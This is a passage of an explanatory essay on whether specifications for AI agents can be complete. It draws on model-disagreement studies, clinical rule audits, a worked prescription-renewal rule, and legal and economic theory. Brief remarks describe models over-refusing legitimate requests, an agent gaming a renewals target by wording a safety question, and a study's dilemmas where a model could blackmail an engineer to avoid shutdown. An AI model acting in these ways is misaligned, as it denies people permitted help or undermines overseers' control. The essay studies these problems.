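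More than 300,000 scenarios remained after near-duplicates were removed, and 12 models answered them. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the scenario's two values. For each value, the standard deviation of these scores was calculated across the 12 models, and the larger of the two results is the scenario's disagreement score. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement.

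To find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in a specification, they turned to five OpenAI models and the version of OpenAI's specification that was public at the time, which OpenAI has since revised. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied, and the majority decided. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, the judges flagged all five models' answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where disagreement was low. ("Flagged" includes answers whose compliance was unclear.)

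If five models try different approaches and none is acceptable, the specification may not allow any acceptable answer. Some of the examples look like this. For instance, when a request has a legitimate research use but could also cause harm, refusing violates the principle of assuming good intentions and helping violates the safety rules.

The judges often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If one judge's objection had been enough to flag an answer, the rate would have been 49.4% instead of 9.7%, so it depends heavily on the method of judging. The disagreements can also reveal questions the specification leaves open. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, one judge accepted the answer because everything in it was true, while another objected that leaving out established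 science was inaccurate. The specification did not settle whether an omission can count as an inaccuracy.

### What disagreement and agreement can show

Disagreement is a reason to look at a case, but it doesn't prove that the text is at fault. Even among the most contested scenarios, the judges left at least one of the five answers unflagged nine times out of ten. Zhang and colleagues found one clear example of another cause. A user asked for a plan for studying synthetic biology, and Claude Opus 4 refused while Claude Sonnet 4 helped. The researchers attributed this to a separate safety filter that only Opus had. Agents may also differ because one is less capable, has seen different information or has made a mistake. Before blaming a policy, Cao therefore checks that the agent relied on a particular clause, that the clause is unclear or silent, and that a competent person could defend the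 agent's decision.

Besides missing conditions, disagreement between models can reveal that a specification is too weak to separate a useful answer from a poor one. For example, when a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered nothing, but the judges found every answer compliant.

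Agreement between models is more dangerous than disagreement, because nobody looks any further. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues judged that this broke the specification's rules about presenting any point of view, but a search for disagreement would have missed it. Whether the models or the rules were right is debatable, but the models share a developer and much of their training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent readers.

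The airline policy has an even clearer case. It allows a travel certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The agents took this to mean that a customer who keeps her reservation unchanged gets nothing. Under the benchmark's intended reading, she should get the certificate. In one such task, three models from three companies made four attempts each, and all 12 failed. Someone who compared the models only with each other could have concluded that the clause was clear.

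Even a low fault rate among the cases where agents agree can produce many faults. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 renewals and agents disagree about 500 of them. At the rates from the OpenAI test, which may well not apply here, about 49 of those 500 would be faulty, along with about 67 of the other 9,500. The clinic would be right to start with the 500, since each is far more likely to reveal a problem, but it would miss more than half of the faults if it stopped there.

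The choice of readers therefore matters, because ten copies of one model will mostly reveal ambiguous wording. A pharmacist, a midwife and a receptionist have different knowledge, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the specification is complete. They also need suitable cases. A test set made up entirely of 60-year-old men can't reveal disagreement about pregnant patients. If the clinic included a woman whose file said she was pregnant, some readers would probably follow the rule and others would refer her, which would expose the omission.

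That would not reveal the third patient's refusal if the note of her call were missing from the file. The clinic would have to ask the receptionist who answered the phone.

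## How clinical rules are audited for contraindications, stale data and refusals

For more than forty years, hospitals have been turning written criteria into rules a computer can run. People check these rules by examining the text, its translation into code, and the records of the patients the rules applied to.

### Auditing the text

In the early 1980s, a program called ONCOCIN advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in trials of experimental treatments. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described a second program that ran an early form of the coverage and disjointness checks on ONCOCIN's rules during development.

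Their worked example is the dose of one chemotherapy drug, Cytoxan. The dose depends on whether the patient's blood counts are good enough for a full dose, whether this is her first cycle of treatment, and whether it is her first cycle since significant radiation. Of the eight possible combinations, only the four with low blood counts, where the patient might need a lower dose, have faults: two have no rule, one has two rules that give different doses, and one has two rules that duplicate each other.

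For each missing rule, the checker printed a draft with the conditions filled in and the dose left blank. An expert could then supply the dose or explain why no such patient exists. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the article, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe report that the checker suggested rules the oncology expert had overlooked. One draft described a meaningless combination, and while discussing it the team realized that several separate yes/no facts were really alternative values of a single fact.

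The checker took its list of values from the rules. The cycle number could be only "1" or "other", because no other number appeared in the rules. If the dose should have changed at the sixth cycle, the table would not have shown it.

In *Improving Clinical Guidelines with Logic and Decision-table Techniques*, Shiffman and Greenes (1994) applied the same idea to a published US CDC guideline on immunizing babies so that they don't catch hepatitis B from their mothers. Even after they removed the impossible combinations, the guideline was still incomplete. Later US advice covers one easily forgotten case by recommending tests after vaccination for babies whose mother's infection status remains unknown indefinitely.

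An audit of the text can show that a recommendation is missing, but not what it should be. In *Using data mining techniques to explore physicians' therapeutic decisions*, Toussi, Lamy and colleagues (2009) looked for the missing recommendations in doctors' treatment decisions. They started from a French guideline for type 2 diabetes, whose six variables gave 192 combinations, and merged these into 16 patient profiles. They distinguished missing rules, where the guideline doesn't cover a condition, from incomplete rules, where it covers the condition but doesn't fully specify the action. They sorted 463 hospital records into the profiles. By their counts, 300 of those patients had a profile for which the guideline specified no type of treatment.

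The 192 combinations cover four current treatments, but not taking three diabetes drugs at once. Prescribing three drugs was judged to have no benefit, so the guideline didn't cover patients already taking them. There were 34 such patients in two of the profiles. For the 18 with badly controlled blood sugar, doctors generally switched them to insulin if their morning glucose was above 230 mg/dl and otherwise left the treatment unchanged.

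An algorithm extracted 27 rules of this kind from the prescriptions. The guideline's next version, in 2006, accepted triple therapy, which the doctors had already been prescribing. But the doctors also tolerated higher blood sugar than either version allowed before stepping up treatment, and a rule learnt from their habits would include that delay. The clinic could study its nurse's past decisions on lisinopril in the same way, as long as a clinician decides which of her habits to keep.

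### Auditing the translation into code

Anani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care*, tried to encode 19 contraindications to thrombolysis, a treatment that dissolves the clot causing a stroke. They used a rule language from openEHR, a set of open standards for health records, and succeeded with 14. The other five included these:

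- "Unclear stroke symptoms" doesn't specify what counts as unclear.
- A "major stroke" on a brain scan has the same problem with "major".
- Blood pressure that stays too high "despite two attempts" at treatment leaves out the time between the attempts.
- "Recent severe haemorrhage" doesn't specify how recent.

A stroke doctor on the team could explain what each of these meant, but the researchers left them out because they thought an objective definition needed agreement among several experts. That was a good decision, because if someone in a hurry or a language model had encoded "recent" as 30 days, nobody reading the finished code would have known that the original was vague.

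The 14 encoded rules gave the same results as a manual check on 49 invented patients. In a later test on 18,400 real patients, reported in *Applying openEHR's Guideline Definition Language to the SITS international stroke treatment registry* (Anani, Mazya and colleagues, 2017), the rules matched a conventional statistical analysis for every patient. Even a small error in translating a rule into code can matter. If a programmer had flagged systolic blood pressures (the higher of the two numbers) of "185 or above" instead of "above 185", the apparent rate of violations in 2006 and 2007 would have risen from 2.5% to 4.0% of treated patients.

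Language models can now do most of the translation of guidelines into rules. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 on cancer guidelines from NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales. The model extracted the medical terms, defined the relations between them and then wrote 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original guideline.

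The model rarely invented content. Its most common error was leaving a detail, such as the word "urgent", out of an otherwise plausible rule. It also consistently failed on the advice to offer a scan *before* draining the bile duct, because it didn't represent the draining as a separate step. These errors are hard to spot because the shortened rule still reads like good medical advice.

Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. On average, 89% of the system's recommendations were correct, and it made 77% of the recommendations it should have. Most errors came from missing or extra facts about the patient, not from faulty rules. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the test didn't show how the others behave. A clinic that tests its agent on typical patients will also leave some rules untested, probably those for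 unusual patients.

### Auditing what happened to patients

The most direct way to audit a rule is to run it on real records and have a person read the charts of patients whose care appears to fail it. One such audit covered 517 people with heart failure at an academic clinic. A computer checked whether each patient had received the recommended care, and reviewers read the doctors' notes for those who apparently had not.

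| Recommended care | Rate according to the computer | Rate after reading the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of heart function | 94.6% | 97.3% |
| Beta-blocker | 90.9% | 92.8% |
| ACE inhibitor or a similar drug | 93.9% | 98.7% |
| Warfarin for an irregular heartbeat | 70.4% | 93.6% |

Nearly four in five of the apparent warfarin failures were wrongly flagged. Usually the doctor had an accepted reason for not prescribing the drug, but it was recorded only in the notes. A larger study of coronary artery disease, with 47,075 patients at five practices, had a similar result. Reviewers checked a random sample of 592 records where software had reported a failure, and in 74.6% of them they found a prescription or a valid exception that the software had missed.

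Software is more accurate when it only has to determine whether something happened. *Testing the Use of Data Drawn from the Electronic Health Record* covered children's care in 13 US health systems. When the software reported that a child had not had a recommended test, the chart confirmed this 86% of the time for one test and 89% for another.

The heart failure audit's method has a serious limitation when applied to the lisinopril rule, because reviewers opened a chart only if a patient seemed *not* to have received the recommended care. A patient who received a drug she should not have had would count as a success, and nobody would read her chart. All three of the clinic's troublesome patients would pass such an audit, because each got her renewal. The clinic therefore has to read the charts of some patients whose renewals went through without trouble.

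A more thorough method compares the whole record with the guideline in both directions. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* (Hatsek, Hochberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for actions the guideline required and also tries to explain each entry in the record. It can grade an action as too early, on time or late. On the records of ten diabetes patients, about five years each, it made 91% of the comments that at least two of three experts had made. The experts individually made between 55% and 75% of the valid comments. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a clinic shouldn't rely on one careful reader. Because the system judges care by the guideline, it wouldn't reveal anything the guideline leaves out.

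Rules also break after people start using them. A 2016 analysis by Wright and others, quoted in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, concluded that malfunctions in clinical decision software are widespread and that existing checks are inadequate to catch them before they reach users. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving the way a drug enters the body. Some alerts appeared when they shouldn't have, and others failed to appear. A common cause was a list of routes that included some that don't carry the drug to the rest of the body, as with many skin creams.

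A rule can break even if nobody edits it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists new clinical advice, changed working practices, software releases and hospital policy among the causes. The clinic would need to repeat its checks after any of these.

### Contraindications

A contraindication is absolute if nobody who has it should get the treatment, and relative if a clinician may decide that the benefit is worth the risk. The same condition can be an absolute contraindication for one treatment and a relative one for another. Pregnancy rules out lisinopril, and there are safer drugs for high blood pressure in pregnancy. On the stroke team's list, pregnancy is only a relative contraindication to thrombolysis, presumably because an untreated stroke is so dangerous. The clinic therefore needs a separate list of contraindications for each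 drug.

Quality measures in the US make a related distinction between exclusions and exceptions. A typical measure divides the number of patients who received a particular kind of care by the number who should have. An exclusion removes a patient from the calculation whether or not she received the care, while an exception, as defined in the eCQI Resource Center's *Denominator exception*, removes her only if she did not. The reason for an exception can be medical, the patient's own choice, or something about the health system.

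Suppose ten patients qualify for a drug. Eight of them get it, one misses out for no good reason, and one is allergic to it. If the doctor correctly withholds the drug from the allergic patient, the score is 8/9 (89%) whether allergy is treated as an exclusion or an exception. If the doctor gives it to her anyway, the score is still 8/9 when allergy is an exclusion, but the dangerous prescription raises it to 9/10 (90%) when allergy is an exception.

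Exceptions are therefore a reasonable way to handle relative contraindications, where prescribing can be the right choice. In the coronary study, doctors prescribed the recommended drug to many patients who had a recorded reason not to take it. Neither exceptions nor exclusions work as a safety check for absolute contraindications, because an exclusion leaves the harmful prescription uncounted. The clinic should separately count its lisinopril renewals for pregnant patients and investigate every one.

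Rules for scoring care can also be too lax about rare conditions. *Testing of Denominator and Numerator Exclusions and Denominator Exceptions*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, calls for evidence that an exclusion or exception occurs often enough. That makes sense for an average, which one unusual patient hardly affects, but a rule for treating patients needs a pregnancy clause even if only one of them is pregnant.

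For the lisinopril rule, the clause could be:

> If the patient is pregnant or planning a pregnancy, or has any other absolute contraindication on the clinic's list, do not renew. Phone the duty clinician today.

The phone call is there because refusing a renewal doesn't stop the patient from taking the tablets she already has at home. Relative contraindications need a different action. If a patient has started taking potassium supplements, for example, lisinopril may raise her potassium too far, but a clinician could reasonably continue the drug with extra blood tests. The agent should refer her to a clinician instead of treating lisinopril as forbidden.

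The new clause creates new gaps. It doesn't define "planning a pregnancy" or specify what the agent should do if the duty clinician doesn't answer. If nobody removes the pregnancy entry after the birth, the agent will still be phoning about it two years later.

### Stale data

Every recorded value has a validity period, the time during which a decision may rely on it. On the stroke list, a lumbar puncture (a needle into the lower spine) rules out thrombolysis for a week, some operations for a month, a head injury for three months and a past brain haemorrhage for life.

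The right period depends on how fast the fact can change and how much harm an outdated value could do. Two values of the same field may need different periods. "Not pregnant" can become false within days, whereas "pregnant" usually stays true for months but always becomes false eventually. An event can also end a period early. If a doctor halved the patient's dose last week, a blood pressure reading from two months ago is poor evidence of her blood pressure on the new dose.

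If the clinic adds the 12-month limit on blood pressure readings, it must also decide what the agent does when a reading is 13 months old. If the agent refuses the refill, a patient whose treatment was working may run out of tablets because she missed an appointment. Under the UCSF standing order, overdue patients get a temporary supply. The clinic also has to specify which date determines a reading's age. If a receptionist types in a reading from an old hospital letter, the software may record the date of entry, and the agent will then treat the reading as new.

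A rule can also go out of date. In the stroke registry, the share of patients treated more than three hours after their stroke began rose from 8.2% in 2006–2007 to 27.9% in 2010–2011. By then the guideline had extended the limit from three hours to 4.5, and only 1.8% of the later patients exceeded the new limit. An auditor still using the old one would have wrongly concluded that care had become much worse. The lisinopril rule should have a review date too, because its threshold comes from a guideline that will change.

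Missing values raise a different problem. Gupta and colleagues warn that their system makes the closed-world assumption, and they want practical versions to distinguish absent, unknown and explicitly negated conditions. In *A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records*, Lim, An and colleagues (2026) checked a Korean hospital's database of about 1.8 million patients. In one table of observations, 23.8% of the text values were missing or unusable. In another table, the field for why an entry had become invalid was blank in every row, but a blank meant the entry was still valid. So the clinic needs to know what a blank means in each field its agent reads.

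An auditor can leave out incomplete records. Anani and colleagues wrote extra rules to find missing values in the stroke registry and exclude those cases from the compliance rates. An agent can't leave out a patient who is waiting for her tablets because her record is incomplete.

### Refusals

Lim and colleagues also found that the database had no table of clinicians' notes, because nobody had collected them. An agent working from such a database would not see the note that the patient had refused lisinopril by phone.

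England has a formal way to record refusals. Under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, general practices earn money for meeting targets, such as controlling their patients' blood pressure. A practice can remove a patient from the calculation if the target doesn't suit that patient. This was long called exception reporting and is now called a personalised care adjustment (NHS England, 2026). One accepted ground is "informed dissent", which means the patient declined a test or treatment after a discussion and the practice recorded the refusal.

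The phone note records that the patient doesn't want lisinopril, but perhaps nobody told her what might happen if she stopped, so her refusal may not be informed. The agent should respect her refusal either way. If nobody has discussed the consequences with her, though, a clinician should call her soon.

To act on a refusal, the clinic needs to know its scope:

- **What did she decline?** It could be lisinopril, every drug of its type, all treatment for blood pressure, or just this month's tablets because she has plenty left. Her reason helps. Lisinopril often causes a dry cough, and a patient who stopped because of that might happily take something else. If she stopped because she wants a baby, the contraindication clause applies to her as well.
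- **How long does it last?** "Not while I'm travelling" ends by itself. "I don't want it" has no obvious end, and she may feel differently after a high reading.
- **Who may ask again, and when?** If nobody may, a decision she made on a bad day could become permanent. If the agent texts her every week, it is pestering her. A sensible compromise is to let her own clinician raise it at the next visit and to forbid the agent from doing so.

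A clause for the rule might be:

> If the patient has declined lisinopril and has not withdrawn her refusal, do not renew. Tell her clinician and the pharmacy.

The clinic then has to decide what counts as withdrawing a refusal. A call from the patient probably should, but the pharmacy's automatic request shouldn't, because a computer sent it. The clause doesn't make clear what to do if her husband orders the tablets, or if she taps "reorder all" in an app.

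Patients who don't reply are another difficult case. Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, reports that one of England's obesity indicators for 2026/27 automatically excludes patients who don't attend after two invitations. Treating silence as a refusal may be fine for calculating a practice's pay, but it would be a mistake for prescription renewals. A patient who refuses lisinopril doesn't want the tablets, but one who doesn't reply may have changed her phone number and still need them.

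### Do exceptions invite abuse?

Anyone who can declare an exception can use it to get around a rule. In the English scheme, removing a patient who misses a target can raise a practice's score and income. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework*, a systematic review, cites the most comprehensive study then available, which found low rates of exception reporting and little evidence of widespread gaming. Pator characteristics such as sex and socioeconomic position explained only 2.7% of the variation in exception reporting. But another study in the review found that people with diabetes were more likely to be excepted if they lived in deprived areas, so a low overall rate doesn't show that exceptions are fair to everyone.

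*Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (Global Family Doctor, 2010) summarizes a US study in which Persell and colleagues had a panel of doctors review the 650 exceptions that physicians at one centre recorded over seven months. The physicians gave no medical reason for 36. Of the other 614, the panel judged 93.6% appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain. No money was at stake, so this is weaker evidence about abuse than the English figures, but it does suggest that honest mistakes are uncommon.

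Reviewing every exception takes a lot of time. Each review took less than five minutes, but the panel needed 65 reviews for every change in a patient's care, which adds up to as much as about five hours. Reviewing a random sample, plus every exception of a dangerous kind, would be a better use of a clinician's time.

An audit could also do without exceptions. *Creation of a synthetic indicator of quality of care* describes a Spanish scheme that gives doctors full marks at 80% compliance, so that they don't lose out when patients decline treatment. This removes the incentive to invent reasons for exceptions, but the score no longer distinguishes a patient who refused a drug from one whose doctor forgot about her, and the clinic needs to know which happened.

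The most important difference between exceptions, for an agent, is whether they stop a renewal or allow one. "Refer the patient if anything in her notes suggests a problem" can take up a clinician's time and delay a renewal, but it can't result in a dangerous prescription. "Renew despite an old reading if the patient has a good reason" could let a dangerous prescription through, and anyone who learns what counts as a good reason can get past the check. The clinic can freely allow exceptions that stop a renewal, as long as it watches the number of referrals, but it should let only clinicians grant exceptions that allow one.

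### The repaired lisinopril rule

With these repairs and a few from earlier sections, the rule might read:

> Follow the first clause that applies.
>
> 1. If the record shows that the patient is pregnant or planning a pregnancy, or has another absolute contraindication on the clinic's list, do not renew. Phone the duty clinician today.
> 2. If she has declined lisinopril and has not withdrawn her refusal, do not renew. Tell her clinician and the pharmacy.
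> 3. If her latest clinic or home blood pressure reading is at least 140 systolic or at least 90 diastolic, refer her to a clinician.
> 4. Renew for 90 days if she has taken lisinopril for at least six months, her latest blood pressure reading is less than 12 months old, her kidney and potassium tests from the last 12 months are normal, and she has confirmed in the past week that she wants the tablets and, where relevant, that she is not pregnant or planning a pregnancy.
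> 5. Otherwise, refer her to a clinician. Mark the referral urgent if she has less than a week's tablets left.

The patient with the three-year-old reading now reaches clause 5. The pregnant patient meets clause 1 if her record mentions the pregnancy. If it doesn't, the question in clause 4 gives her a chance to mention it. That question also helps the patient who refused the drug. Clause 2 misses her if her refusal is recorded only in a note of a phone call, but the agent can't renew until she confirms that she wants the tablets.

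The original rule had six combinations to check. This one has 540, counting two values for time on the drug, five for the reading (high or low, each recent or old, or none at all), three for the tests, two for contraindications, three for refusals (standing, withdrawn or never recorded) and three for her reply (yes, no or none). The agent renews in only two of them, although those two may well include most of the clinic's patients. Clause 5 and the fixed order give every combination exactly one prescribed action.

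The rule still handles some patients badly. One woman replies "yes, but I've been fainting", and the agent counts that as a yes. Another shares a phone with her daughter, who answers for her. A man takes an interacting drug that isn't in his record because he bought it abroad. A patient with a blood pressure of 85/50 qualifies for another 90 days of tablets to lower it, because the rule has never had a minimum reading.

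## Whether any specification can be complete

The clinic could add a minimum blood pressure to its rule and have a clinician read any reply longer than "yes". Somebody would then think of another patient whom the rule handles badly. A sceptic can turn this experience into a general argument:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the circumstances that bear on the right action.
2. When a circumstance arises that the specification omits, the specification prescribes the wrong action or none.
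3. An agent acting alone has nobody to correct it.
4. So no specification is good enough for an agent to act alone.

If this is right, the checks in the previous sections can improve a specification but can never justify removing the nurse who approves renewals.

### Why the list has no end

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, encountered premise 1 in the 1970s while trying to write common sense as sentences of logic. To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and a reader will still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

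Ordinary logic makes the problem worse because it is monotonic, as McCarthy explains in *Circumscription*. A conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. Suppose the clinic writes its original rule in logic, and "renew" follows from a patient's five years on lisinopril and her reading of 128/82. Adding "she is pregnant" can't remove that conclusion, so the rule has to contain every exception before the agent applies it.

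McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, lets the agent assume that the only obstacles are those it can infer from what it knows. It concludes that the boat will work, then withdraws the conclusion if it learns of a broken oar. Circumscription is much like the closed-world assumption and has the same weakness, since an agent that doesn't know about the oar will set off anyway. But with circumscription, an agent doesn't need a full list of obstacles if it can recognize one when it meets it.

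Philosophers have a more radical version of premise 1. According to Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of "open texture" in a 1945 paper. As Margalit summarizes it in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can settle how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because we can't envisage them all. Ogleznev distinguishes this from vagueness, which more accurate rules can remedy. Open texture is the possibility that a term will become vague, and no rule removes that possibility.

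Even a phrase that looks as precise as "blood pressure below 140/90" can leave some cases unsettled. Some people with severe heart failure now live with an implanted pump that moves blood continuously. They may have very little pulse, and an ordinary cuff may not give two reliable numbers. Someone writing a rule in 1960 could hardly have settled whether such a patient's pressure was "below 140/90", because no such patients existed then.

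The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into law. As Bix (1991) describes his view, a legal rule has a core of plain meaning, and the difficulty lies in deciding how far its general terms extend. Hart's example is a rule against vehicles in the park, which clearly covers a car but may not cover a bicycle. Lon Fuller answered with a working Second World War truck that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller used this counterexample to insist that a rule's language alone could never determine a legal outcome.

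That seems too strong, since most cars at the park gate raise no doubt. But Fuller's truck is a better guide to the clinic's problem than Hart's bicycle. As with the bicycle, it is unclear whether the rule's wording covers the home reading. The original wording plainly covers the pregnant patient, as it does the truck on a pedestal, but applying the rule to her still gives the wrong result.

Economists make a more modest claim. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call contracts between people "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete". In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give some of the reasons: people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through and drafting every term takes a lot of work. They see the same obstacles in AI, where designers make errors and some of what people value is hard to measure. These are mostly reasons why a complete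 list would take too much work, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody could write one.

### What optimization does to an omitted attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also provide the best theoretical support for premise 2, a theorem about an agent that pursues a goal which leaves out something its user values. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The state of the world has *L* attributes. The user's utility *U* is continuous and goes up whenever any attribute does.
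- Resources are limited. A state *s* is possible only if C(*s*) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also goes up with every attribute. At the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The agent receives a "proxy" utility that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*. The proxy is continuous and goes up with each of those.
- The agent keeps improving the proxy until it gets as high as possible, or grows without limit.

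Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would increase, so the state could not have been final.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being is hard to measure.

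Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below 0. Total utility is their sum, 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total could rise to 20, when all four equal 5. If the system continues, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, for a total of about 14. The proxy rises throughout, and a brief test would show total utility rising too.

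The second theorem gives the exact condition under which this can become arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for every utility level *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, which here means roughly that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while utility stays at or above *u*. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings the user's utility down to any given level, however low, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it fails, there is some incomplete proxy for which this result doesn't hold.

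Adding a small unwanted reward can be as harmful as leaving something out. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward *M* for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The designer also mistakenly gives a reward of *M*/20 for a useful step on the way. The agent then earns the most on average by staying at that step forever.

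These results are about agents that maximize a score, but the clinic's agent only applies a rule. It mistreats a pregnant patient when one turns up, but it doesn't look for ways to renew more prescriptions. If the clinic had told it to maximize renewals per day, it might have learnt to word the pregnancy question so that few patients answered yes. That is a good reason to give an agent a rule instead of a target when the target leaves something out.

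The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, even under adversarial assumptions, a user can gain from the agent's work by updating the proxy at regular intervals in response to how resources are currently allocated. So an incomplete goal is much less dangerous if somebody keeps revising it.

### Closed domains, judgement and questions

Premise 1 is false in a closed domain, where the rules fix which facts matter. In chess, whether a move is legal depends only on the position, whose turn it is and a few facts about earlier moves. Software can close part of a domain too, as the retail tools did by rejecting further changes to an order that an agent had already modified.

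Closed domains cover fewer situations than they seem to, though. If a chess player's opponent collapses at the board, the player should get help, which the rules of chess don't cover. Similarly, even if the clinic limits which drugs and quantities its agent may send, it can't limit what happens to its patients.

Even in an open domain, a specification can cover circumstances nobody listed. The rule "Refer the patient if a renewal might harm her" applies to pregnancy, the heart pump and dangers nobody has discovered yet. The difficulty moves from writing the rule to applying it, because the agent has to know what might harm her.

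This is also the main reply to premise 2. A park keeper who knows that the rule exists to keep the park quiet and safe will probably let the memorial in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can reproduce the human thinking that connects an incomplete contract with the law and custom around it. An agent with that ability could refer the pregnant patient even though the original rule prescribes a renewal. But an agent allowed to override the rule whenever it thinks the rule's purpose requires it may also do so when the rule was right. The agent also can't use judgement to discover a refusal in a phone note that it can't open.

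As for premise 3, an agent that acts without approval for each action can still stop and ask. How often current agents do so when they should is an empirical question. A pharmacist or the patient may also catch a mistake afterwards, which is enough if the clinic can cancel the renewal before she collects the tablets, but not if they have already harmed the fetus.

The argument also proves too much, because nothing in it is specific to AI. If it were sound, the clinic should not leave an experienced clerk in charge of renewals for an evening, since her instructions are also incomplete and nobody is there to correct her. The sceptic can fairly reply that she would notice a strange case and phone someone. But then the outcome depends on who is following the specification, so the sceptic has to give up premises 2 and 3.

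### When to write a rule and when to rely on judgement

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Do not drive above 50 km/h" is a rule, because lawmakers fix its content before anyone acts. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to create, while a standard costs more each time somebody has to interpret it, so a rule is worth writing when similar cases come up often.

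A simple version of the calculation is:

> Write a rule if *n* × (*s* − *r*) > *F*

Here *n* is the number of cases, *s* the time it takes to judge one case under a standard, *r* the time it takes to apply the rule to one case, and *F* the time it takes to write the rule. If a clinician spends 240 minutes writing a clause that cuts the work on each case from 11 minutes to 1, the clinic recovers that time after 24 cases. The clinic should write a pregnancy clause even if it expects fewer than 24 pregnant patients, because one wrong renewal could do far more harm than a few wasted hours.

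A specification can be long without being a set of rules. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) distinguishes how detailed a command is from when somebody supplies the detail. A prompt that lists twelve considerations for the agent to weigh is a detailed standard, while "no vehicles in the park" is a very simple rule.

A language model can draft a clause in seconds and apply a standard very cheaply, so in Kaplow's calculation the cost of labour matters less and the harm from mistakes matters more. A court gives a standard its content after the event, which for the clinic could be after a patient has taken the tablets for a month. It would be better for clinicians to decide unusual cases as the agent refers them, and to write a new rule when the same kind of case keeps coming back.

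### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, to rely more on judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The revised document is organized around five values: the model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open about what it does, help people make their own choices, and take care over its work and the people it affects. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision keeps firm safety boundaries but drops most of the detailed guidance on style.

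*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes new passages from the Spec that describe two opposite ways to fail. A model that follows instructions only literally fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", while one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to raise overlooked consequences, but not to treat its prediction of what a user might decide as the user's actual decision. The same applies to OpenAI's own instructions, including those in the Spec.

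This is sensible guidance for the clinic's agent. The agent should tell someone about the pregnancy instead of renewing silently. If it finds the third patient's refusal, it shouldn't send the tablets on the theory that a high reading would change her mind. Still, the five values can conflict, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

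In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published seven months before the revision, OpenAI also argues for keeping explicit rules. It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but says that intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs people want. If a model's only instruction is "be helpful and safe", nobody can tell whether it has misbehaved or argue about where a boundary should be. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to supplement it. This is a convincing case for written rules, but it doesn't show that they could ever be complete.

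### Whether training in reasons carries over to new cases

A standard works only as well as the judgement of whoever applies it, so it matters whether training can give a model judgement that works in unfamiliar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They start from a version of premise 1, that nobody can train a model on every possible scenario.

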